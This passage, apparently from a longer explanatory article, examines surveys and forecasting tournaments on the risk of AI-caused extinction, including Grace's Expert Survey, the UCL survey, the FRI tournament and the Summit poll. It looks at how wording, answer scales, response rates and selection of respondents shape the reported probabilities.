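A 10% probability within ten years implies a constant annual rate over seven times that implied by 10% by 2100. If the higher rate continued for all 74 years, the probability by 2100 would be 1 − exp(−0.0105 × 74), or about 54%. At the lower rate, the probability within ten years is only 1.4%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for ten years, so a speaker who gives 10% by 2100 agrees with him only if she thinks most of the danger falls in the next decade. Shendruk restated his figure as a chance of extinction by 2030, but at a constant rate, 10% over ten years comes to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

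A constant rate is a reasonable model for asteroid impacts, because the conditions that produce them change little from year to year, but it is a poor model for a new technology. Suppose someone expects superintelligence around 2035 and thinks that people will either keep control of it in the first few years or lose control for good. She would put the annual risk close to zero now, high in the late 2030s, and close to zero again afterwards. She could consistently estimate the probability of catastrophe as 0.1% by 2030, 10% by 2040 and 10% by 2100.

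People who forecast AI risk do seem to think this way. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group of skeptics and a group of concerned forecasters, who initially put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and 25% respectively, according to Karger. The skeptics gave 30% for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours, and the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* puts the concerned group's median for the same harms at 40%. If the concerned group's rate up to 2100 stayed constant for a thousand years, catastrophe would be about 98% probable. They gave 40%, even though the list of harms was longer, so they must expect most of the danger to come this century. The skeptics' rate, held constant for a thousand years, would give only about 1.3%. The longer list of harms explains some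 of the difference between 1.3% and 30%, but the skeptics probably also expect much of the danger to come later.

The 2026 panel's forecasts also imply that the annual risk varies over time. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median forecasts of the chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. That is roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year after that. These are medians of separate answers, so together they may not match any single expert's view.

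The formula still helps to check whether two estimates are as close, or as far apart, as they look. To learn what a speaker believes about timing, one has to ask for her probability at two or three different dates.

### The answer scale

Changing the answer format had the largest effect of any wording change. Alongside its tournament, FRI surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the domain experts' 3%.

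FRI then put the question differently to respondents from the same sample. It first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X. The pseudonymous blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These medians were lower than those from the earlier wording by factors of 750,000 and 600,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

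FRI changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Readers who commented on FRI's announcement of the tournament results proposed testing the changes separately. One group would see the probabilities of the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see only common events, such as a die landing on five, and then answer in the form "1 in X".

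The experiment also doesn't show which answers are better. The examples may have lowered people's estimates toward the odds of a lightning strike. But titotal points out that percentages may raise estimates, because the percentages we meet in daily life nearly always lie between 1 and 100. At least one set of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and both may be.

Karger describes a follow-up in which his team removed the rarest events from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest number left. He isn't sure whether they are badly calibrated or just wanted to say that the risk is very low. If they meant the latter, an answer of "1 in 30 million" means little more than "the lowest option".

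Karger suspects that something similar happens at the top of the scale. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI. When the interviewer asked whether she saw no chance of human extinction, she answered (in Karger's paraphrase) "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." As a probability, 15% is higher than Hubinger's 10%, but in conversation she seems to have meant "not very likely". Percentage answers also vary from one public sample to the next. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites an earlier survey of Americans in which the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

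As of September 2024, Karger had not tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, replying to readers of the announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the second format cut the experts' answers by even a factor of 1,000, their 3% would become 0.003%.

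The answer format also affects AI researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents by what year machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the other half for the probability that this would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second, a twofold difference that is far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

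### Does 5% mean 5%?

The median AI researcher in Grace's surveys has put the risk of extinction or similar at 5% or more, and critics have suggested that many respondents meant something far smaller. Grace replies in her FAQ that a respondent who believes 0.0001% and feels she should enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, and "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%". Many other respondents wrote 10% or 50%, and Grace asks what those answers mean if 5% really means less than 1%. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has replicated an effect as large as FRI's. Researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI also give similar or somewhat higher numbers, when they should give lower ones if more thought about rare events reduced people's estimates.

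Her first reply works well against rounding, but people can arrive at 5% in other ways. Titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't erupt, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed arrived at his number without rounding, by treating his ignorance as a reason to keep the probability above a few percent. An AI researcher who has never studied extinction might do the same.

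The responses FRI collected also count against Grace's argument. The median estimate for extinction from all causes was exactly 5% when respondents answered in percentages, and it fell to 1 in 15 million in the other format. Presumably many of the people whose estimates fell had started at around 5%, so people evidently can write 5% without being committed to anything like it. But these respondents were members of the public, and AI researchers may be more committed to their numbers.

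Her last reply is weaker than it looks, because people who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to spend time thinking about its effects. Grace is right that the FRI experiment doesn't show that researchers' 5% "really" means one in a million, but it does give reason to doubt that they would still answer about 5% if the question used a different format. Putting the "1 in X" question to a few hundred AI researchers would be a cheap way to test this.

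### Why small probabilities are hard to check

With ordinary forecasts, researchers could settle such a dispute by checking which format gives more accurate answers. Forecasting tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and a forecaster says f, her expected score is (f − p)² higher than if she had said p.

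Suppose the true probability is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Her estimate is ten times too high, but the error adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to her expected Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, over a hundred times as much, though most people would consider that mistake minor. So anyone competing for a good Brier score has almost no reason to work out whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%.

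A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, penalizes errors in small probabilities more heavily. The same tenfold error is then penalized about a third as much as saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. But no scoring rule can make up for the shortage of events. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the probability that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that probability is about 74%. A researcher who saw none of the 300 happen would therefore have evidence of about 15 to 1 in favor of 0.1% over 1%, which is fairly strong. But her evidence for 0.01% over 0.1% would be only about 1.3 to 1. To tell one in a million from one in 30 million, she would need millions of events.

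Forecasters can also look skilled merely because they were asked about unlikely events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that simple algorithms did well on the tournament's short-run questions partly because many of those questions concerned improbable events, which then did not occur.

Karger proposes getting around this by testing people on rare events whose frequency is already known. He tried it on Rodriguez during the interview, asking for the chance that a given American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. He told her that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer, he said, was around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate and made it much more accurate, so examples of rare events do not always lower people's answers.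 However, this was one question put to one person, and there are no records of AI catastrophes like the ones insurers have of bee stings.

Asking the question may distort the answer. FRI's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* says researchers have long known that people mostly treat a very small probability as zero, but treat it as much bigger than it is once they are asked to think about it. If that holds for AI, elicited estimates will tend to be too high, while people who have never been asked will worry too little.

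### Rewarding forecasts of what others will say

FRI also had to give its forecasters a reason to try hard on questions about 2100, since they would not live to collect a prize for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that researchers should add measures based on what other people think when feedback on accuracy is this slow. In one such method, reciprocal scoring, the organizers ask a forecaster to predict another group's answer and pay her according to how close she comes. They can do this as soon as the other group has answered.

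If another group is well informed and tries to get the answer right, the best way to predict its answer should be to think hard about the question. Karger and his colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions whose answers they could check. They paid 500 people for accuracy and 500 for predicting what a set of superforecasters would say, and they gave the remaining 500 no incentive. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one.

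How well reciprocal scoring works depends on which group the forecaster has to predict. Karger gives the example of predicting a random New Yorker's view on a complex subject, where the best answer might be 50%, whatever the truth. In the tournament, forecasters predicted the answers of superforecasters and experts, which is more sensible but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to believe that the risk from AI is 10%, but knows most superforecasters put it below 1%. Reciprocal scoring rewards her for answering below 1%. If the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting that mistake. The test with 1,500 people could not reveal this weakness, because superforecasters are known to be good at short-run questions, but nobody knows whether they are good at questions about extinction.

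For this reason FRI also asked for each forecaster's own belief, without reward, and mainly reported those answers. It found that the forecasters who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. But people often assume that others think as they do, so a forecaster whose own view is close to the typical one will predict the typical view well without knowing anything more about the risk. The finding therefore may not mean that better judges of the risk are less worried.

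A forecast of other people's opinions is also easy to misreport as the probability of an event. FRI asked its expert panel what share of panelists would later say that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario by 2030. The average expert expected 23% of them to say so, and FRI at first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. In November 2025, a reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, objected that FRI had not asked the experts for a probability, and FRI corrected its report. An expert who was certain that progress would not be rapid could still have answered 23% if she expected that share of the panel to say it had been.

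## Surveying AI researchers, and reading the results

The claim that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest wave with published results is from October 2023, so it records what researchers thought three years ago. In July 2025 a forum user asked for newer surveys (AlexChalk, 2025, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*). Grace replied that her 2024 results should be out soon, but they don't seem to have appeared by the start of December 2026.

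### How the Expert Survey works

Grace's team selects experts by publication record rather than reputation. In 2023 the researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They found email addresses for 92% of these people and invited all of them to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

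The team first tried the survey on two pilot groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes, and 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses (15%) answered.

Nobody saw every question. Most questions went to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which kept the survey short and let the team compare different wordings. Nearly everyone got one of the three versions of the question about extinction or similar disempowerment:

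- 1,321 people got the general version with no deadline. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%.
- 655 people got the version with a 100-year limit. Their median was also 5%, and their mean was 14.4%.
- 661 people got the version about losing control of AI. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%.

The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. The people in each group were chosen at random, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between the first and third means less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, the 10% figure depends partly on how the question was worded.

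Wording had a far larger effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, a milestone they call high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

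The extinction answers barely changed between 2022 and 2023. The mean for the first version rose from 15.7% to 16.2% and the median stayed at 5%, while the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Researchers may have a settled view of the risk that doesn't depend on timing, or 5% may just be the number people write down for something bad that they can't rule out.

### Asking for a worry instead of a probability

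In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

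The UCL team invited 99,516 people, drawn at random from authors who had posted AI papers on a preprint server since 2020, and did not pay them. It analyzed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered the question about worries. The team read these answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some in as many as three.

The 3.4% depends partly on how they drew the categories. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0% of answers, and "disempowerment" had another 1.0%. A respondent who feared that people would permanently lose control of AI could have been counted in any of the three. Together they come to at most 8.4%, which is still a small minority.

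The two surveys are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as her greatest worry, because she sees misinformation already happening. Similarly, a homeowner with fire insurance may well say that her leaking roof worries her most.

The 2023 Expert Survey found that respondents were concerned about AI but also thought much of the concern about it was misinformed. When they rated how much concern eleven possible AI problems deserved over the next thirty years, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Their median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was 5% or more. Yet when the survey asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

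Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team's summary of its own survey, answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the question about worries counts only each respondent's top worry. A researcher who ranks extinction a close second looks the same in the results as one who thinks the idea is nonsense.

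Still, the UCL result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 5%. A one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies would be a far greater harm in expectation than anything most people fear from misinformation, so we would expect more of the researchers who firmly believed in it to name it first. They may have meant that the danger is far off, since two of the three versions of Grace's question set no deadline. Or the 5% may not be a firm belief, as the experiments with answer scales suggested. The UCL survey can't distinguish between these explanations. It also reached a somewhat different population, including social scientists who study AI and researchers in other fields who use it as a tool.

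### What each team says about the other

O'Donovan and colleagues think the Expert Survey's framing undermines its findings. They object that it treats researchers as having special insight into the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' views are. They also point out that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In their summary for Responsible AI UK, they say they value researchers' answers as evidence of current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

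Grace partly agrees. In the AI Impacts FAQ she calls the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable, but she gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people have often said that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Second, governments already rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide to rush or regulate a technology, and she thinks it is better to rely on the guesses of many well-informed people than on those of whoever happens to be in charge.

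Her first reason is hard to dispute. In the 2023 survey, 57.8% of 2,704 respondents gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad", such as extinction. That is about 1,560 published AI researchers, and response bias doesn't change that count. The complaint about hidden diversity seems overstated, since Grace and colleagues stress that answers vary widely on almost every question. Half of the respondents also rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction.

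Grace's criticism of the UCL survey mostly concerns who took part. She puts its response rate at 4%, against 15% for her own, and says the team reported no efforts to reduce or measure bias from people who didn't respond. She also notes that the team apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts all 7,595 surveys that people started. The 4,260 responses they analyzed are 4.3% of the people they invited, so Grace's figure is fairer.

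She wrote this before the March 2026 paper, which addresses some of her complaints. It describes how the team drew the sample, which she had found opaque, and says they kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. It also concedes that some self-selection is likely. But it doesn't compare the people who answered with those who didn't, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much the low response rate matters.

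### Smaller and more selected panels

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds so they can reconsider their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. This is the MIT study in which the estimated probability of a loosely defined "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks.

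The experts also judged the risks in a scenario where people take pragmatic measures against them. Co-author Noetel reports that five risks still came out above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The last two show that a catastrophe in this sense can be very different from extinction.

These probabilities are also difficult to combine. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. The risks are clearly not independent, because a single AI-assisted cyberattack could count under several of them, and the abstract gives no overall figure. The study is therefore more useful for ranking risks than for estimating the chance of a disaster.

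The highest estimates come from the most highly selected group of respondents. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equaled the median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

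The question did not mention AI, so the answers should cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. They also combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, which some respondents wanted to keep separate. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad.

People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of reducing it, and the organizers acknowledged that their sample probably overrepresents people who are worried. One critic went further and argued that the organizers had invited people partly for their views and given them memos by prominent members of the same community before polling them. An organizer replied that many attendees had thought about these questions beforehand, and that many had probably answered before they read the memos. The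 memos may therefore have had little effect, but the guest list would still have skewed the result. The survey is good evidence of what leaders in AI safety believe, but it would be a mistake to report it as what "AI experts" believe.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on November 7 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey favor slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The article's summary does not identify the survey or its participants. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 35% of respondents preferred slower progress over the following five years and 38% preferred faster. The difference between the two results is large, but it may not reflect a change in opinion, because the 2023 question asked which speed would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future and didn't offer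 stopping as an answer.

### Who answers

The Expert Survey had a 15% response rate, so its results could be misleading if worried researchers were even modestly more likely to respond. Among those who responded, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. If such researchers were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be about 41%, and the median would fall below 5%. If they were only 1.4 times as likely to respond, their true share would be almost exactly half.

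Grace's team looked for such a bias in several ways. Using public information, they compared 369 people who responded with 589 who did not. Compared with the average invitee, people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond, women 66% as likely, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations 69% as likely. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues say that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate these differences.

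Uneven response rates bias the results only if the groups that responded less also hold different views. Respondents in industry and academia had the same median estimate for extinction, 5%. Women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and their median was 10%, so a representative sample might have been slightly more worried.

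Hardly anyone gave up when they reached the questions about extinction, though some critics suspected that unworried researchers had. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace worked out that even if all the missing answers had come from the least worried people, the median would still be 5%.

Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Among those who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability for extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%. People who have hardly thought about a topic are unlikely to take a survey in order to warn others about it, so the 5% evidently did not come from activists.

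The same evidence makes the 5% less impressive as a forecast, because people who had hardly considered the question gave the same median as the whole sample. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about it gave a median of 9%, though Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may think about it more.

In one of the paper's tables, 71% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%. Readers should not repeat this figure, because in another table the same group's median for those outcomes is 5%. The two can't both be right, since if 71% answered above 10%, the median must be above 10% too.

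A less obvious selection effect occurs before any invitations are sent. Someone convinced that AI research could kill everyone may avoid or leave the field, and so not appear on a list of conference authors. People also have reasons to think well of the field that employs them. Both effects would make surveyed AI researchers appear less worried than a group with the same knowledge and no career at stake. Neither survey measures the size of these effects.

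### Questions that assume advanced AI

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that the Expert Survey asks people to assume that HLMI will exist. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. They did not define AGI, so it may not match Grace's HLMI, but the answers suggest that many researchers would not accept the Expert Survey's premise.

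He is right about one important question, in which all respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then say how good or bad its long-run effects would be. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. Someone who gives that answer but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone ever builds HLMI should put the chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 2%. A newspaper that reports her answer as a 5% chance of disaster leaves out the assumption that HLMI will exist.

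The objection is much weaker against the three extinction questions listed earlier, which didn't require respondents to assume HLMI and still had medians of 5% or 10%. But these questions came near the end of the survey, after respondents had spent some time imagining machines that outperform people at everything. That may have made a catastrophe easier to picture and raised their estimates. A future survey could test this by putting the extinction questions first for a random half of respondents.

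### Averages and headlines

A reporter could truthfully write any of these headlines about the 2023 survey:

- AI researchers see a 5% risk of human extinction or similar (the median for the first version of the question).
- AI researchers see a 16% risk (the mean for the same version).
- Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk (51% did, in the version about losing control).
- Most AI researchers expect more good than harm (68% found good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones).

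The mean of 16% and the median of 5% come from the same 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities, so it would be false to say that the typical AI researcher sees a 16% risk. It would also be false to say that AI researchers agree on 5%, since the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The mean is also more sensitive to the form of the question. One question asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. A direct question about extinction or disempowerment also got a median of 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. One would expect the first question to have the higher mean, because "extremely bad" should cover more than extinction and disempowerment, and assuming HLMI should if anything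 make both more likely. Perhaps some people who have no idea write 50% when there is a single blank, but do so less often when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes. The median is safer for comparing surveys with different formats.

The UCL survey's 3.4% can't be compared with Grace's 5%, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a probability.

### Reading the next survey

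| Survey | Sample | Date | Event | Horizon | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 published AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Same | 655 | October 2023 | Same | 100 years | 5% |
| Same | 661 | October 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same outcome | None | 10% |
| Same | 2,704 | October 2023 | "Extremely bad" effects, assuming HLMI | Long run | 5% |
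| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 authors of AI papers | June–July 2024 | Existential risk named as greatest worry | None | No probability asked; 3.4% of answers |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts | Late 2025 | Catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; no overall figure |
| Summit on Existential Security | 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |

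Some questions to ask about the next survey:

1. Whom did the team invite, and could people get on the list because of their views about AI risk?
2. How many of the people invited gave answers that the team used? It is worth doing the division oneself.
3. Did the invitation mention risk, and did anyone check how the people who ignored it differ from those who answered?
4. What exactly had to happen, by when, and did AI have to cause it?
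5. Did the question tell people to assume that someone builds advanced AI?
6. Is the percentage in the headline a probability or a share of respondents?
7. If it is a probability, is it a median or a mean, and how widely did the answers vary?
8. Did the team try more than one wording, and did the answers agree?
9. When did people answer? The publication date can be more than a year later.

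## Forecasting tournaments and the forecasters' track record

Respondents to the Expert Survey spent about 16 minutes on it. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had months to research their answers, write out their reasons and try to change one another's minds. The answers to some of the shorter-run questions are now known, so FRI could also check how well the participants forecast.

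### How the tournament worked

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that the tournament had 169 participants. They included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* ("XPT" is the tournament). The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological threats, so only some had special knowledge of AI.

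FRI collected forecasts in four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for revisions again.
4. Each team looked at what other teams had forecast, and members could revise one last time.

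All participants had to answer the questions about extinction and mass death, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. They also explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

FRI put money in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on the short-run questions. For questions about 2100, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what others will answer. Participants also voted for the teammates who wrote the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes.

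The median AI expert finished with a 3% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, as Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023). For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among experts and about 2% among superforecasters.

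Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the same groups had started with median extinction forecasts of 6% (experts) and 0.5% (superforecasters). The gap fell by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio matters more to someone multiplying these probabilities by a number of deaths, and it fell from 12 to about 8. Karger doesn't put much weight on this convergence. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Unless the first and last medians cover the same people, some of the experts' fall from 6% to 3% may only reflect who left.

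The experts gave high numbers to some risks but not all. Both groups put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%. Alexander noticed that the groups also gave fairly similar answers about natural pandemics and global warming, where both could start from past data. They disagreed more about things that have never happened.

### Why so few people changed their minds

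Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants mostly looked for evidence to support what they already believed, because a forecast about 2100 would not be proven wrong soon enough to embarrass them. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those participants also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

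The first observation is weak evidence for this explanation, because anyone who honestly expects the danger to arrive after 2040 would produce the same pattern of forecasts. The second is better evidence, since it shows that the worried participants misjudged opinions they had spent months reading about.

Participants blamed the format. One, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on one forecast about pandemics. Feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten most of his reasoning. His teammates were "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant had wanted to set up calls because he had never changed his mind in a comment thread.

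In an account that Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says that 59 questions were far too many. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, which convinced him that the problem might have a solution.

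Karger, who followed the debates as they happened, remembers experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Such exchanges didn't bring the two sides closer. The format probably made agreement harder, but it can't be the whole explanation, because FRI later gave a smaller group much more time to discuss only AI, and they hardly converged either.

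### What FRI found when it checked

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, which checked forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But neither individual participants nor the median of all their forecasts beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

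On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
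| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are far from independent, since the same advances in language models lie behind all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' picture of AI progress, which overstates the evidence. It is safer to treat the outcomes as one or two surprises, which favor the experts' picture by perhaps 3 to 1 or 10 to 1.

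The forecasts about climate technology, unlike those about AI, were too optimistic, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Someone who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI questions but badly on these. The AI experts and the climate experts were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that the AI experts were merely lucky, but it's a reason not to be too impressed by their success on four questions where optimists about the same technology did well.

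### Does an error about capabilities carry over to catastrophe?

Superforecasters badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is harder to judge whether they also underestimated the chance that AI kills everyone, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

The case for "yes" begins with the reasons participants gave in 2022. According to Karger, those who worried less about AI were more confident that something would slow its progress. They expected regulation or a shortage of data, for example, to end the steady gains from building larger models. So far, developments since mid-2022 have counted against that view.

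The superforecasters also agreed that the risk depends on capabilities. In a survey after the tournament, their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, a little below their tournament answer. It rose to 1% when FRI told them to assume that AGI exists by 2070, which they gave a median probability of 13%. FRI defined AGI here as AI that can cheaply replace all human labor, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. If the superforecasters underestimated the chance of AGI, their own answers imply that they underestimated the risk of extinction too.

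On the same figures, though, even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise their estimate only to about 1%, a third of the AI experts' median. The rest of the gap concerns what happens once such systems exist: whether developers can align them, whether people will use dangerous ones anyway, and whether an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed. AI's scores on mathematics tests don't settle these questions. People who misjudged how fast AI would improve may also have misjudged what AGI could do, which would make their 1% unreliable too, but nobody has tested this.

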